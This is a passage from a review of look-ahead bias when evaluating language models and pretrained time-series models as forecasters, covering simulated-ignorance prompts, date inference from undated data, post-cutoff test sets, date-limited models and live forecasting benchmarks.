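The team then told the models to assume the date was the end of the month before the outcome. The table shows how this changed the models' claims and how accurate their dated "predictions" were.

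| Model | Claims to know, without and with a date | Correct before its knowledge ends | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% → 1% | 83% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37% → 46% | 45% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 33% → 4% | 48% | 33% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63% → 0% | 51% | 29% |

The instruction nearly eliminated three models' claims to know the outcome, but it changed no model's accuracy by more than about a point. The last two columns somewhat exaggerate the difference, because the team set each model's knowledge cutoff where its accuracy dropped. This matters little for GPT-5, whose accuracy dropped at the cutoff its developer had stated.

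Instructions to ignore later knowledge worked somewhat better on questions from forecasting tournaments. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models up to 477 yes-or-no questions, some resolved before all the models' cutoffs and some after. They scored the forecasts by Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Telling the models to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48 per cent of the gap in scores between the two groups.

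The later questions might have been harder, so the team also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September 2024, scored worse, at 0.204, although it did slightly better than DeepSeek on questions whose answers neither could have known. Reading a model's reasoning does not reveal the problem. Models trained to reason at length almost never mentioned later events, yet they had a larger remaining gap than the others, 0.086 compared with 0.064.

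Removing dates from the data does not reliably hide the period from a model. In *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026), a language model received undated economic data for each of 147 months and named the exact month 81 per cent of the time. *Fake Date Tests* (2026) keeps the data the same and changes only the stated forecast date. A model that used only the data it was given would produce the same forecast, but none of the tested models passed. Models can also recall revised figures. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, found that models mixed first published values with later revisions.

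### Recall does not always improve a forecast

A model may remember an outcome without using it in a forecast. In the consumer-confidence study, the model could recall the index to within about 2 points on average, but its recall errors did not appear in the forecasts. The simulation's improvement over a no-change forecast was also smallest in the months the model remembered best, the opposite of what would happen if the forecasts relied on memory.

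Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, tested recall and forecasting separately. They first gave models only a quarter's date and asked whether American growth had been above 2 per cent. Their measure, the AUC, is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen strong quarter than to a weak one. Guessing gives 0.5, but one model scored 0.64 even though its training data ended in 2011, before about half of the outcomes. Models can score above 0.5 by associating certain periods with strong growth, so 0.5 is too low a benchmark for detecting memory. Seven modern models scored between 0.66 and 0.83, and six of them did significantly better than a series of models that could not have known the outcomes.

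The team then used the models to read Federal Reserve documents and added the readings to a forecast of current-quarter growth. With readings from models that might remember later events, the RMSE ranged from 0.9 per cent higher to 3.4 per cent lower than with readings from models that had seen nothing later. None of these differences was significant, but with 50 quarters the test could reliably detect only reductions of about 9 to 13 per cent. The underlying forecast also failed to beat the average of past growth. The study therefore doesn't rule out a leak that lowers the RMSE by a few per cent.

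Results for share prices, where there are far more outcomes to test, are mixed, so the size of the leak has to be measured for each application. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, found that a model trained only on text available at each date used news to predict next-day returns about as profitably as state-of-the-art models, and concluded that the leak was modest. *DatedGPT* (2026) reports that models whose training data covered the outcome period earned an extra 0.264 percentage points per standard deviation, significant at the 1 per cent level.

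### Testing on data from 2026

The simplest remedy is to test on data from after the training cutoff. Meyer and colleagues recommend starting the test after the latest training date of any model in the comparison, which also removes leaks through related series. This leaves a short test period, and every new model moves the start date later.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, compared 13 forecasting methods on data from 2026, using models released before that year. The table gives the lowest MASE in each class (lower is better). The classical methods include ARIMA, a seasonal naive forecast and Theta, which combines a trend with smoothing. The middle column covers machine-learning models trained on earlier data from the same dataset.

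| Data | Test period | Classical | Trained on this data | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views, daily | 14 days | 0.928 | 0.870 | 0.689 |
| Wikipedia page views, weekly | 13 weeks | 1.499 | 1.202 | 1.073 |
| Wikipedia page views, monthly | 8 months | 0.746 | 0.786 | 0.620 |
| Weather, hourly | 48 hours | 1.191 | 1.093 | 1.043 |
| Air quality, hourly | 48 hours | 1.024 | 0.903 | 0.895 |
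| Electricity, hourly | 48 hours | 1.045 | 1.227 | 1.155 |
| Exchange rates, daily | 14 days | 2.405 | 2.539 | 2.390 |

All six pretrained models beat every classical method in each of the first five rows. Picking the best of the six after the test gives the pretrained class some advantage, but that doesn't explain wins that all six achieved. They were also faster than automatic ARIMA, which took a median of 3.8 seconds per series, compared with 0.07 seconds or less for each pretrained model.

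Their lead over models trained on the same data was smaller, at 21 per cent for daily page views, 5 per cent for weather and 1 per cent for air quality. For electricity, Theta had the lowest error, though the leading pretrained models were not significantly worse. For exchange rates, no method was distinguishable from the seasonal naive forecast.

The short test periods limit what can be concluded from these results. All the hourly tests cover the first two days of January 2026, one of which is a public holiday with unusual electricity demand. The 300 weather series and 46 electricity series add many outcomes but no new dates, and the significance tests treat the series as independent. The pretrained models' 80 per cent intervals were also too narrow overall. For electricity, they contained only 62 to 69 per cent of outcomes.

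A pretrained model can be familiar with a field even when the test data are from after its training period. Most of TimesFM's training data consisted of Wikipedia page views up to late 2023. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi ranked the six pretrained models on each series, the TimesFM models were on average 0.53 places ahead of the Chronos models on Wikipedia series but only 0.09 places ahead on the others. This suggests that familiarity helped TimesFM, although its design may simply suit bursts of web traffic.

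The model's familiarity with Wikipedia traffic is useful to someone who needs to forecast that traffic, but it makes the result weaker evidence that the model would do as well in a field missing from its training data. Familiarity explains only a small part of the win on Wikipedia data, because the best Chronos model had a MASE of 0.734 for daily page views, still far below ARIMA's 0.928.

### Models that stop at a date

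Another remedy is to train a separate model for each date, using only information available by then. This keeps decades of history available for testing, but the models are usually small. DatedGPT's models have 1.3 billion parameters each, and *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that its date-limited models are weaker than current ones. In Qian and colleagues' test, models of this type scored close to chance even on facts from before their cutoffs. These models haven't seen later data, but their forecasts are weak evidence of what a large model with the same cutoff could do.

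Carriero and colleagues avoided the problem by training their model, MACROCAST, on artificial data. The model has only one million parameters and was first trained on about ten million simulated series. For each forecast date, they then fine-tuned it on simulations from statistical models, such as VARs, and on rearranged stretches of the real data, using only figures published by that date. The fine-tuning takes nine minutes, so they could repeat it for every month from 1999 to 2024.

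They compared its forecasts for 123 American monthly series with those of a recursive AR(1). MACROCAST had a lower RMSE for about 80 per cent of the combinations of series and horizon, but the gains were usually small. The median reduction was 2.9 per cent one month ahead and 0.5 per cent a year ahead.

Employment was the main exception. One month ahead, MACROCAST's RMSE was 25 per cent below the AR(1)'s. Part of that gain reflects a weak benchmark, since a VAR also beat the AR(1), by 14 per cent. MACROCAST still beat the VAR by about 13 per cent, which is a substantial improvement, and its parameters contained no later data. However, its designers knew the history of 1999–2024 when they built it, as Klimek and colleagues knew about the financial crisis.

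Chronos-2 came out in October 2025 and may have seen much of the test period. Its median reductions were 2.3 per cent one month ahead and 0.4 per cent a year ahead, slightly smaller than MACROCAST's, so it was apparently not reproducing stored outcomes on a large scale.

### Live tests

When researchers test on recent data, they can still look at the outcomes before they choose a model or a test period. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026), a study of the carbon intensity of Nordic electricity, therefore separates two tests. The first uses outcomes from after the models' release, which the researchers already had when they produced the forecasts. In the second, a scheduled program issues a 96-hour forecast while most of those hours are still in the future.

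*TS-Arena* has used the second approach for a year of energy data. Each model builds up its record gradually as outcomes arrive, so a new model starts with none. The wait matters little for hourly electricity data, but with annual data, developers would have replaced the model long before there were enough outcomes to judge it.

A model that appears accurate on past data can forecast poorly in real time. In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) prompted ChatGPT to forecast past American inflation as if the outcomes were still unknown, and found its accuracy comparable to that of existing benchmarks. When they collected its forecasts in real time, they found them largely inaccurate and out of date.
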